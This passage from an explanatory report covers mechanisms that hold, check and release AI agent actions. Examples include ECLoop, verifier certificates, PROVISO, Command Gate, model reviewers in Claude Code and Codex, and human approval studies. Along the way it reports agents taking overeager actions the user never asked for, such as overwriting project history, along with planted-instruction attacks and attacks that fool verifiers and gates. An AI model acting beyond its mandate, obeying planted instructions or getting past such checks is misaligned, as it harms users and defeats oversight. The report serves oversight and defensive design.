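3. The record contains no view of either caller, so ECLoop holds the edit and tells the agent what is missing.
4. The agent opens both callers. Each expects two values back, so the proposed edit would only have moved the crash somewhere else.
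5. The agent proposes a new edit that returns "Plato" and an empty last name. ECLoop lets it through.

ECLoop keeps track of the missing evidence in two ways. Write *C*<sub>t</sub> for the conditions grounded by step *t*, and *Z*<sub>t</sub> for the events in the record so far. The global evidence gap contains every unmet condition:

*U*<sub>t</sub> = {φ ∈ *C*<sub>t</sub> : sat<sub>φ</sub>(*Z*<sub>t</sub>) = 0}.

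The action-specific gap contains only the unmet conditions that apply to the proposed action *a*:

*U*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) = {φ ∈ *U*<sub>t</sub> : φ applies to *a*}.

The action may proceed only when *U*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) is empty. In step 3, the global gap contains the callers and the tests, while the gap for the edit contains only the callers. By step 5, the gap for the edit is empty, although the agent still hasn't looked at the tests.

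ECLoop adds the global gap to the agent's prompt at every turn, so the prompt shows early that the agent will need to look at the tests. But the edit doesn't have to wait until the agent has looked at them. If ECLoop used a single list for both purposes, it would hold the edit for evidence that matters only at submission. ECLoop holds the same target at most three times, then lets the action through and records which conditions remain unmet.

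### Checking the record instead of the agent's claim

ECLoop checks whether the conditions are met using the recorded trajectory, the log of the agent's commands and their output. It ignores the agent's own claims, such as that it has read the callers. It turns each command into events that record which lines the agent displayed, what it searched for, what it changed and whether a test failed. Fixed rules compare these events with the conditions, without calling a language model.

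A model's claim that it has investigated enough is weak evidence because the same model produces the edit. If its assessment is wrong, the claim will probably still be confident, but the log doesn't depend on that assessment.

The agent may still misread what it has seen. In the example, it could open `make_label`, overlook that the code expects two values, and propose the same faulty edit again. ECLoop would release the edit because the record shows that the caller's code reached the model, and the condition doesn't test whether the model understood that code. An agent could also satisfy the condition by printing the files and ignoring them.

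A condition that requires a particular result is harder to satisfy by accident than one that only requires the agent to read something. ECLoop's reproduction condition requires the program to fail in a recognisable way before the edit, which opening a file can't achieve. A developer could also require the callers' tests to pass on a trial copy of the code with the edit applied. This would catch the faulty version of `split_name` if the tests cover one-word names.

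Stronger evidence usually takes longer to get, though. A warehouse scan proves that a parcel arrived but not that the jacket is inside. If the shop requires a worker to open the parcel and record its contents, it will catch an empty box, but honest customers will have to wait until somebody has time to look.

### Results on 500 software repairs

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests determine whether its repair works. The team ran two models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-mini) in two agent programs (OpenAI's Codex and mini-swe-agent, a minimal research agent). Each pairing of model and program attempted each task once with ECLoop and once without.

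| Agent program | Model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |

All four improvements are statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so some of the gains and losses are due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

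The choice of agent program mattered more than ECLoop for GPT-5-mini. The model solved 56.2% of tasks in plain mini-swe-agent and 50.8% in Codex with ECLoop. A developer whose agent program suits the model poorly might gain more by replacing it than by adding a governor.

The lost tasks are the closest measure here of harm from holding. In three of the combinations, the agent lost between 2 and 3% of the tasks it had solved without ECLoop, and GPT-5-mini in Codex lost about 8%. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent kept proposing an action without the required evidence, used up its three holds, and then made an incorrect repair when ECLoop let the action through. This can't be the whole explanation, because without ECLoop the agent could make unsupported edits from the start, and it still solved these tasks. The holds may have pushed it away from a repair that would have worked, or the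 two runs may have differed by chance.

Token use fell even though the totals include the call that drafts the conditions. The average cost per task also fell, by 1.5 to 10.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute the savings to the agent working less on repairs that were going to fail. Their explanation fits the mini-swe-agent results, where savings were largest for the weaker model, which had more failures to avoid.

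Xu and colleagues report token use and cost but not elapsed time. Each hold adds at least one exchange with the model, and running a program to reproduce a bug can take minutes while using few tokens. The average repair may well have finished sooner because the agents processed less text, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

A coding agent can use these holds to open a file and get the missing evidence immediately, whereas a customer-service agent holding a refund has to wait for the parcel to arrive. The results therefore support holding an action when the agent can investigate further, but they provide little evidence on holds that depend on outside events.

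### Which part of ECLoop helps

Xu and colleagues removed parts of ECLoop and ran GPT-5-mini on 100 of the tasks to separate the effect of the hold from the effect of the advice.

| Version | Tasks solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full ECLoop | 68 |
| No list of missing evidence in the prompt | 63 |
| No update of the evidence after each step | 59 |
| No check before edits and submission | 58 |
| Plain-language summary instead of structured conditions | 58 |

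Without the check, ECLoop still gave the agent advice on what to investigate but no longer held its actions. The agent solved ten fewer tasks, so advice alone did not replace the hold. With only 100 tasks and one run of each, differences of about five tasks could be due to chance, so the order of the lower four rows means little.

The team also tried Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its finished repair and revises it up to three times without having to gather new evidence. This lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5.

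### How far to trust the test

The same model drafts ECLoop's conditions and drives the agent. If it misses the relevance of a related function, it may leave that function out of both the conditions and its own investigation. Grounding the conditions in the code reduces this risk but can't supply a condition that the model failed to propose. A different model could draft the conditions, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. They also note that vague bug reports would produce worse conditions, and that the reports in this benchmark are clearer than most because human reviewers screened them.

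The benchmark also has problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, such as tests that required a function name the bug report never mentioned. Even an excellent repair could fail these tasks, which number about 82 and make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

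OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the official fixes or the exact wording of some tasks, so they must have seen this material in training. The audit didn't cover the two models in the ECLoop experiment, but the tasks come from public code that many AI developers train on, so both models have probably seen some of it.

The differences between runs with and without ECLoop are therefore more informative than the absolute scores. Both runs use the same model on the same task, so a broken test or a memorised fix usually affects them equally. But some of the flawed tests check for behaviour that the bug report doesn't mention, and an agent that has to read related code may be more likely to add that behaviour. Part of ECLoop's gain would then come from a flaw in the benchmark. The baseline looks normal, since GPT-5-mini's 56.2% in mini-swe-agent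 is close to the 59.9% that Epoch AI cites from the benchmark's own leaderboard for simple agents.

### Certificates from separate verifiers

ECLoop can rely on its log because the coding tools produce it. An agent that works from screenshots and web pages has less reliable evidence, because the page may be misleading or the model may misread it. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying agents, in which small separate programs called verifiers check what is on the page, and the component that proposes an action is not allowed to certify the facts that authorise it.

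Each kind of action has a list of required facts. Before an agent can send an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect what the user asked for, and the attachments must be allowed. A verifier issues a certificate for each fact it confirms. The certificate records the fact's type, value, position on the page and source, along with the verifier, the verifier's confidence, the time and a trust label. A text-recognition program might certify that the words "Pay Vendor A" appear on the screen, with confidence 0.93 and the label "untrusted". That certificate establishes that the words are there, but it doesn't authorise a payment.

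A gate made of ordinary code then compares the certificates with the list and gives one of three answers:

- **Allow**, if acceptable certificates cover every required fact.
- **Ask**, if the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible.
- **Block**, if the evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing.

"Ask" is the closest of the three to a hold, with the user supplying what is missing. The refund wouldn't qualify for "ask" because the payment is irreversible, so the gate would presumably block it on Monday. The shop would still need a buffer to keep the proposal until Thursday.

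Zhang and colleagues tested the full system on 200 tasks they had generated. None of the 140 unsafe actions got through, and all 60 harmless tasks finished. In a second test with a real browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. The other five (14%) were false holds, all of them page loads from unverified domains that the gate referred to the user.

The checks are fast. Reading the page and issuing certificates took under 200 milliseconds per task in the first test, and the gate's decision took a few millionths of a second. Neither figure includes the time a user takes to answer.

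Zhang and colleagues divide the remaining risk into three parts. The probability that an unsupported claim turns a "block" or "ask" into an "allow" is at most

δ<sub>schema</sub> + δ<sub>impl</sub> + Σ<sub>p</sub> ε<sub>p</sub>,

where δ<sub>schema</sub> is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, δ<sub>impl</sub> is the chance that the action gets around the gate, and ε<sub>p</sub> is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies the unsupported fact *p*. The sum covers all the unsupported facts on the list.

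The first term can be large. When GPT-5.4 wrote the lists for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the 50 facts that experts considered necessary, or 88% on a more lenient comparison that grouped similar facts. Automated attacks on the lists and a final expert review raised coverage to 100%, with less than a minute of expert time per tool. But the experts had also defined what counted as complete, so the lists may still omit facts that a real attacker might exploit. ECLoop faces the same risk, because a model also drafts its conditions and no expert reviews them.

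Attackers can also fool verifiers. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks aimed at the verifiers got past the gate. After the team made four fixes, none of 1,700 did, but the team designed the fixes with these attacks in mind. When it attacked two unprotected verifiers together, all 100 attempts succeeded. Using several verifiers therefore helps only if an attacker can't fool them all at once.

### Weighing evidence by its source

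Evidence can be accurate and still come from a source with no right to authorise the action. *PROVISO* illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains the amount and the sentence "transfer the payment to account C". The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can decide who gets the money.

PROVISO is a controller that separates trusted observations, which come from the user and the organisation running the agent, from external ones, such as web pages and tool results. An action is admissible if trusted observations authorise its operation and target, while the remaining details may come from either kind of source. The controller labels each piece of text by source and learns from past outcomes which actions were safe and useful, rather than applying the admissibility condition as a written rule.

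PROVISO compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or a different way to continue the task. When the choice is only between release and refusal, it estimates the probability that the action is unsafe and refuses if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Developers set the threshold on sample data. A lower threshold reduces wrong releases but causes more false refusals. PROVISO cannot wait for further evidence, so it decides how to weigh the evidence it already has.

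On ToolSafe, a benchmark of safe and unsafe tool calls, the PROVISO controller missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones out of roughly 700. On AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material that an agent reads, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time with PROVISO and 3.46% with SecAlign, the competing defense that best preserved usefulness. Under attack, agents completed 85.4% of tasks with PROVISO and 83.4% with SecAlign. Without attacks, they completed one more task out of 97 with SecAlign than with PROVISO.

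In a separate payment test, the trusted and external sources disagreed in a quarter of the cases. PROVISO normally checks the evidence twice so that it can re-examine conflicts. Without the second check, its usefulness score fell from 88.5% to 78.5%, while unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4%. The second check mainly allowed more legitimate payments to go through.

These results depend on fitting the controller separately to each benchmark, using labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. A team with no record of past mistakes would have little to train it on. To choose between two ways of continuing a task, PROVISO also has to run both first in a restorable copy of the environment, which takes extra computation. Nobody has yet tested PROVISO against attacks designed to defeat it. An explicit condition such as "the recipient must appear in the user's request" is less flexible, but a developer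 can write and inspect it before any mistakes occur.

### Whether a model's confidence counts as evidence

On Monday, the model's confidence that an action is right can't replace the missing scan, even though releasing actions based on confidence would require no verifiers or waiting. Confidence draws only on information the model already has, so at best it reflects how often such customers are honest.

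The way developers train and grade models may also encourage overconfidence. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that standard tests reward guessing confidently more than admitting uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 7,488 recorded tasks and let the model that proposed each action issue the certificates for its own facts. Every unsafe action went through, just as with no gate. They also gave Claude Opus 4.7 the text of 150 claims made by agents, without the certificates, and asked whether each claim had trusted support. It matched the certificate-based answer a third of the time, no better than random guessing among the three possible answers, so the wording of a claim is evidently a poor guide to the evidence behind it. The model tended to accept claims that contained phrases such as "trusted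 instruction".

A model's internal activity might be more informative than its words. Ruddell cites Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), who extracted signs of whether an answer is correct from a model's internal states before the answer was complete. In his own experiments, he looked for a warning signal in these states while a model was heading towards a wrong answer. He found none in two of the three models that he could test, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the third, Phi-3-mini, the signal appeared 57 tokens before the model settled on its answer, or between one and two seconds on a home computer.

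That warning appeared consistently when Phi-3 always chose the most likely next token, but in only 17 of 50 runs when the model chose tokens with some randomness, as many deployed systems do.

The finding that two of three models gave no warning is too weak to generalise. The models have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and some of the results come from a single trial. In the 50-run comparison, Ruddell tested a different version of Mistral from the one he had classified as silent. He hasn't published the formulas for the signal, and his company sells assessments based on the method.

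The main example is also a questionable test of error. The model had to multiply a number by "the number of steps taken so far", and the prompt redefined "step" so that reading the problem counted as one. Ruddell scored the resulting answer, 48, as wrong because the usual reading gives 36. A model that accepts the new definition is following its instructions, so the lack of internal conflict may not mean it failed to notice a mistake.

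A governor can hold a finished proposal for as long as it takes to check it against outside evidence, whether or not the model showed any sign of doubt. Ruddell concludes that no monitor or human reviewer can intervene in time without a warning, but this doesn't follow for a governor, because what he calls commitment, the point at which the model settles on an answer, comes before the tool call.

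An internal warning could still be a useful reason to hold an action that has met its stated conditions, though it would add some false holds. Detecting one would require access to the model's internal states, which companies that offer models only over the internet generally don't provide. The absence of a warning should not be a reason to release an action, since even Phi-3 usually produced none when its output was partly random.

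## Choosing whether a rule, a model or a person gives the release

Once a developer has stated the evidence condition for an action, a rule, a model or a person has to check it and release the action. For the $180 refund, a rule can search the warehouse log for a scan of the parcel. A language model can also read the customer's messages and judge whether her photo shows a torn jacket. An employee can do both and phone the warehouse if something looks odd, but takes longer and costs the shop more per decision.

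| Releaser | Time per decision | Main cost | What it can judge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Microseconds to a few hundred milliseconds | Writing and updating the rules | Facts that the records hold in a fixed form | Releasing a bad action that meets the stated conditions |
| Model | One or two model calls | Tokens for every review | Anything in the text it receives, including what the user asked for | Treating a loosely related request as permission |
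| Person | Tens of seconds, plus the time before she looks | Wages | Facts outside the records as well | Approving out of habit |

### Rules and the finite action list

A rule works best when every action arrives in a fixed form. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, which proposed the Command Gate, therefore starts from a finite list of typed actions:

*F* = (*A*, *T*, *P*, σ).

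Here *A* is the list of action types, *T* specifies what kind of value each parameter takes, *P* contains the policy conditions, and σ is the function that allows or denies a proposal. In the shop, *A* might include PayRefund(order, amount), where the order must be an existing order number and the amount must be a sum of money. Each action then goes through three steps.

1. **Propose.** The model picks an action from the list and fills in its parameters, such as PayRefund(4417, $180). It can't write a raw call to the payment service.
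2. **Decide.** Ordinary code evaluates σ, using the parameters and the context, such as the user's identity and the permissions for the session.
3. **Execute.** If σ returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the action into a real tool call.

The paper's theorem guarantees that, if σ is correct and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can make an action *a* run when *a* ∉ *A* or σ(*a*, params, ctx) = deny. This follows almost directly from the design, because only the adapter can run a tool and it runs only what σ allows. It is harder to ensure that σ is correct and that every action passes through it.

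The theorem doesn't establish that an allowed action is wise. As the paper points out, a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones. If the shop's rule checks only that the order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the order's price, σ allows the jacket refund on Monday, before the parcel arrives, and the theorem still holds.

Rules are fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives microseconds for a lookup in a fixed table, and tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a check of the task's scope or an argument's origin. At 100 milliseconds per check, 300 tool calls would add half a minute to a task, so the paper suggests a fast path for familiar calls and a slower one for new or risky calls. The Command Gate paper's figures of under 50 milliseconds per decision and under 5% false holds are targets, not measurements.

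A rule can also consider earlier steps if the governor records them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks which data an agent used to make each file. If a user wants only invoice totals to leave the company, the monitor can block an email whose attachment was made from the raw invoice rows, even if the recipient is permitted. It doesn't call a language model, and it added a median of 24 milliseconds per check. In 240 runs with malicious content, it cut the number with unsafe effects from 110 to 13. The agents, which used two small open models, completed slightly fewer harmless tasks with the monitor, 206 of 240 (85.8%) instead of 214. When part of the event record was missing, harmless completion fell to 76.7%, because the monitor blocked actions it couldn't verify.

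Some rule systems can pass a case on instead of deciding it. The function in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate", and it returns "deny" if the rules are unavailable. That default is sensible for payments, but an outage in the rule service would stop every refund.

### Model reviewers in two coding agents

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a system that replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a model's decision. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse through version control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether to allow other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

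The reviewer model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. If that answer is "block", it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to release an action. The slower pass cut false holds on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised wrong releases from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

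*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and blocks network access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent running GPT-5.4 reviews the request. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in its documentation, *Auto-review*, because the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person.

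In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

| Measure | Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Codex Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
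| Share of reviewed requests approved | No figure given | About 99% |
| False holds | 0.4% of harmless calls in internal traffic | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Wrong releases of overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Wrong releases in simulated attacks or leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 data leaks | 0.7% of planted-instruction cases |
| Added time | No figure given | No figure given |

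The two columns can't be used to rank the products, because each company used its own test cases. Anthropic measured its rate of wrong releases on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. OpenAI counted the user's approval as the correct answer when it measured false holds. Users often approve without reading, so the resulting figure measures agreement with them more than accuracy.

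In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A model reviewing refunds might similarly treat a manager's "please sort this out for her" as permission to pay before the parcel arrives.

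BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a test outside Anthropic. The testers wrote 128 prompts about maintenance tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services, varying how specific and how risky each request was. Auto mode released 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and held 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%). Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the model reviewer, which missed 70% of the bad ones. By subtraction, 51 of the 115 wrong releases never reached the reviewer, so the fixed rules must have let them through, and a better reviewer would not have stopped them. Another Claude model did most of the grading, with human checks, and the prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, so the rates are better read as a warning about vague requests than as an estimate of everyday risk.

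Later tests with planted instructions were more favourable. In July 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks for Anthropic against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without it. The same tests gave better evidence from Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. A model reviewer can therefore make a large difference when the agent itself is easier to mislead.

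Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Model reviews also use tokens, though Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them in August. *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the reviewer accounted for far more of a month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had chosen. The figures come from one customer's dashboard, but they are consistent with a design in which every request outside the sandbox needs another model call.

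### How often people stop a bad action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

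Hospitals have a similar problem with computer alerts about prescriptions. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites Slight and colleagues, who found that nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses, so busier wards might explain some of the difference, and it relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

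*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work to assess each alert, or they may stop noticing an alert they've seen many times. Clearer requests would help with overload, while removing repetitive, harmless requests would help with desensitisation. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

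Fatigue doesn't explain most of the testers' failures, though, because they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The rarity of those commands may matter more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Hossain and colleagues also tested human reviewers, and half of the requests in that test were malicious.

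| Experiment | Bad requests shown | Bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |

The tasks and people differ too much for a firm conclusion, but reviewers did much worse when bad requests were rare. A shop whose agent rarely proposes wrong refunds probably shouldn't expect its clerks to catch half of them. Clerks do have more reason to care than Anthropic's testers, who weren't protecting their own code.

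### What a reviewer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each and varied the information on the screen, with 20 volunteers seeing each version. Many of the bad requests looked harmless on their own, such as an email to a permitted recipient with forbidden data in the attachment.

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
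|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, but reviewers took more than twice as long. Organising the same facts around the consequence saved about five seconds and may have reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points, though the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also approved fewer harmless requests after each change, so a small part of the improvement may come from general caution.

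For the jacket refund, a useful request would contain four things:

- **Target:** order 4417, one jacket, and the card used to buy it.
- **Current state:** the warehouse scanned the parcel on Thursday, and the shop hasn't already refunded this order.
- **Exact change:** pay $180 to that card.
- **Reason:** the customer reported a tear, and the shop refunds torn items after the return scan, with links to her message and the scan.

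These facts should come from the governor's own records, not the agent's summary, as in Hossain and colleagues' design. The current state also matters for model reviewers. Auto mode's reviewer now receives the status of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

Approval prompts in coding agents often don't show exactly what will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. If a command runs a script, for example, the user has to open the script to learn what she is approving.

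People may also pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of the difference must arise because plans are easier to improve, while most prompts concern safe, routine commands. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes reviewing only the finished result as the usual practice in current agents. That works for a draft but is too late to stop a payment.

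### What human review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent in banking, and tokens for 20 to 25%. McKinsey presents these figures as typical of that kind of task, not as measurements of one bank's agent, and doesn't explain how it calculated them. They also exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and maintenance, so oversight's share of the total cost is smaller.

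In the same article, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of runs when an agent helps to open customers' accounts. If both estimates applied to one agent, with 15% of runs reviewed and oversight at 72.5% of variable costs, reviewing every run would multiply the oversight cost by nearly seven and total variable costs by about five. Cheaper models would barely reduce that total. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler.

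### Approving every action or only a few

Yan's experiment gives the best evidence for requiring a person's approval for every action. People who decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions stopped 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had flagged, and stopped 53.9% of the excessive ones. The model had flagged all seven excessive actions, so each one that went ahead in this group had a person's approval. Yan doesn't report whether the gap is statistically significant, and it may be due to chance.

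A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They stopped only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but total time wasn't reliably lower (129 seconds compared with 142) once the time to write the rules was included. A person who writes a rule may still have to decide each case, and may even be less careful once the rule exists.

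Asking the user to approve every action therefore suits short sessions in which only the user knows what she wants. Eighteen decisions took Yan's participants less than two and a half minutes. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and people avoid approval prompts when there are that many. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

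Human approval also added very little to a model's review in Anthropic's experiment. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 of 1,053, but people would still have had to answer every prompt.

Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses manual approval and for what.

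Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the automated alternative, and the outside test of auto mode gives reason for caution. The evidence still supports asking people about fewer actions in long sessions, because a prompt that almost nobody reads offers little protection, but it doesn't support removing careful review where a mistake would do serious damage. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

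### Assigning each class of action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would cause. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow one, and a person decides whatever remains. Claude Code and Codex add a model check before the person, so the person sees only what neither the rules nor the model could settle. The clothes shop could divide its actions the same way, setting the amounts by what it can afford to lose.

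| Action | Releaser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an order or drafting a reply | Rule allows | Nothing outside the shop changes |
| Reserving a replacement jacket | Rule allows, within a stock limit | The shop can cancel the reservation |
| Refund larger than the price paid | Rule refuses | The shop never pays one |
| Refund up to $200 with a matching scan | Rule releases | The log contains the evidence in a fixed form |
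| Refund up to $50 based on a photo, with no return | Model releases or passes it on | Somebody has to interpret the photo, and a mistake costs little |
| Larger refund without a scan | Person decides | The evidence is incomplete and the payment is hard to recover |
| Change to the refund rules | Person decides | A mistake would affect every later refund |

If rules settled 80% of 50 refunds an hour and the model another 12%, four would remain for a clerk who can check 20, so she would have time to read them. The shop should still check a sample of the refunds that rules release, because a refund released by an overly broad rule never reaches the model or the clerk.

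A governor also needs a procedure for exceptions, such as when a manager wants to refund a loyal customer whose return parcel got lost. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* specifies such a procedure but doesn't test it. In this procedure, a person's approval can't satisfy a failed condition. The person can authorise a different action or change the rule, and the result goes through the same checks as any other proposal. The manager would therefore approve a "goodwill payment" with its own spending limit, and the log would still show that no parcel arrived.

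## Keeping a held action valid while circumstances change

A held action becomes stale when the facts behind it change, so an action that was right when the agent proposed it can be wrong by the time the governor releases it. For example, a $180 refund might wait from Monday to Thursday for a warehouse scan. If a clerk refunds the customer by hand on Wednesday, the scan still arrives on Thursday, and a governor that checks only for the scan will refund her twice.

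Many stale proposals are still sound. If the customer only changes her phone number, the shop still owes her the refund. The governor therefore needs a check at release that stops the second payment without stopping every refund whose records have changed.

### A stock order that waits two days

On Monday, the clothes shop's agent proposes to buy 100 jackets at the supplier's current price, for at most $10,000 in total. The price is $90 per jacket, and the shop has 20 of these jackets and may stock at most 150. The order meets both limits, since it would cost $9,000 and bring the stock to 120. The order then waits until Wednesday for a manager's approval.

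Write *t* for the time when the agent read the data and *s* for the time of release. Besides releasing the order with no check, the governor could require one of three things:

- Nothing in the shop's database has changed between *t* and *s*.
- Every record that the agent read has the same version number at *s* as at *t* (a database can raise this number whenever somebody edits the record).
- The order still meets its conditions: 100 × price(*s*) ≤ $10,000 and stock(*s*) + 100 ≤ 150.

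| Change before Wednesday | No check | Any change anywhere | Change in the data read | Recheck of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague edits a scarf's description | Correct release | False hold | Correct release | Correct release |
| The price rises to $95 | Correct release | False hold | False hold | Correct release |
| The price rises to $105 | Wrong release | Correct stop | Correct stop | Correct stop |
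| A delivery raises the stock to 80 | Wrong release | Correct stop | Correct stop | Correct stop |
| The jacket's record gains a recall notice | Wrong release | Correct stop | Correct stop | Wrong release |

Atomix checks the data a transaction read and aborts the transaction if it relied on outdated facts. Rechecking the conditions instead avoids the false hold that this check causes at $95, but it misses the recall because nobody wrote a condition about recalls. All of these checks miss a recall notice that appears only on the supplier's website.

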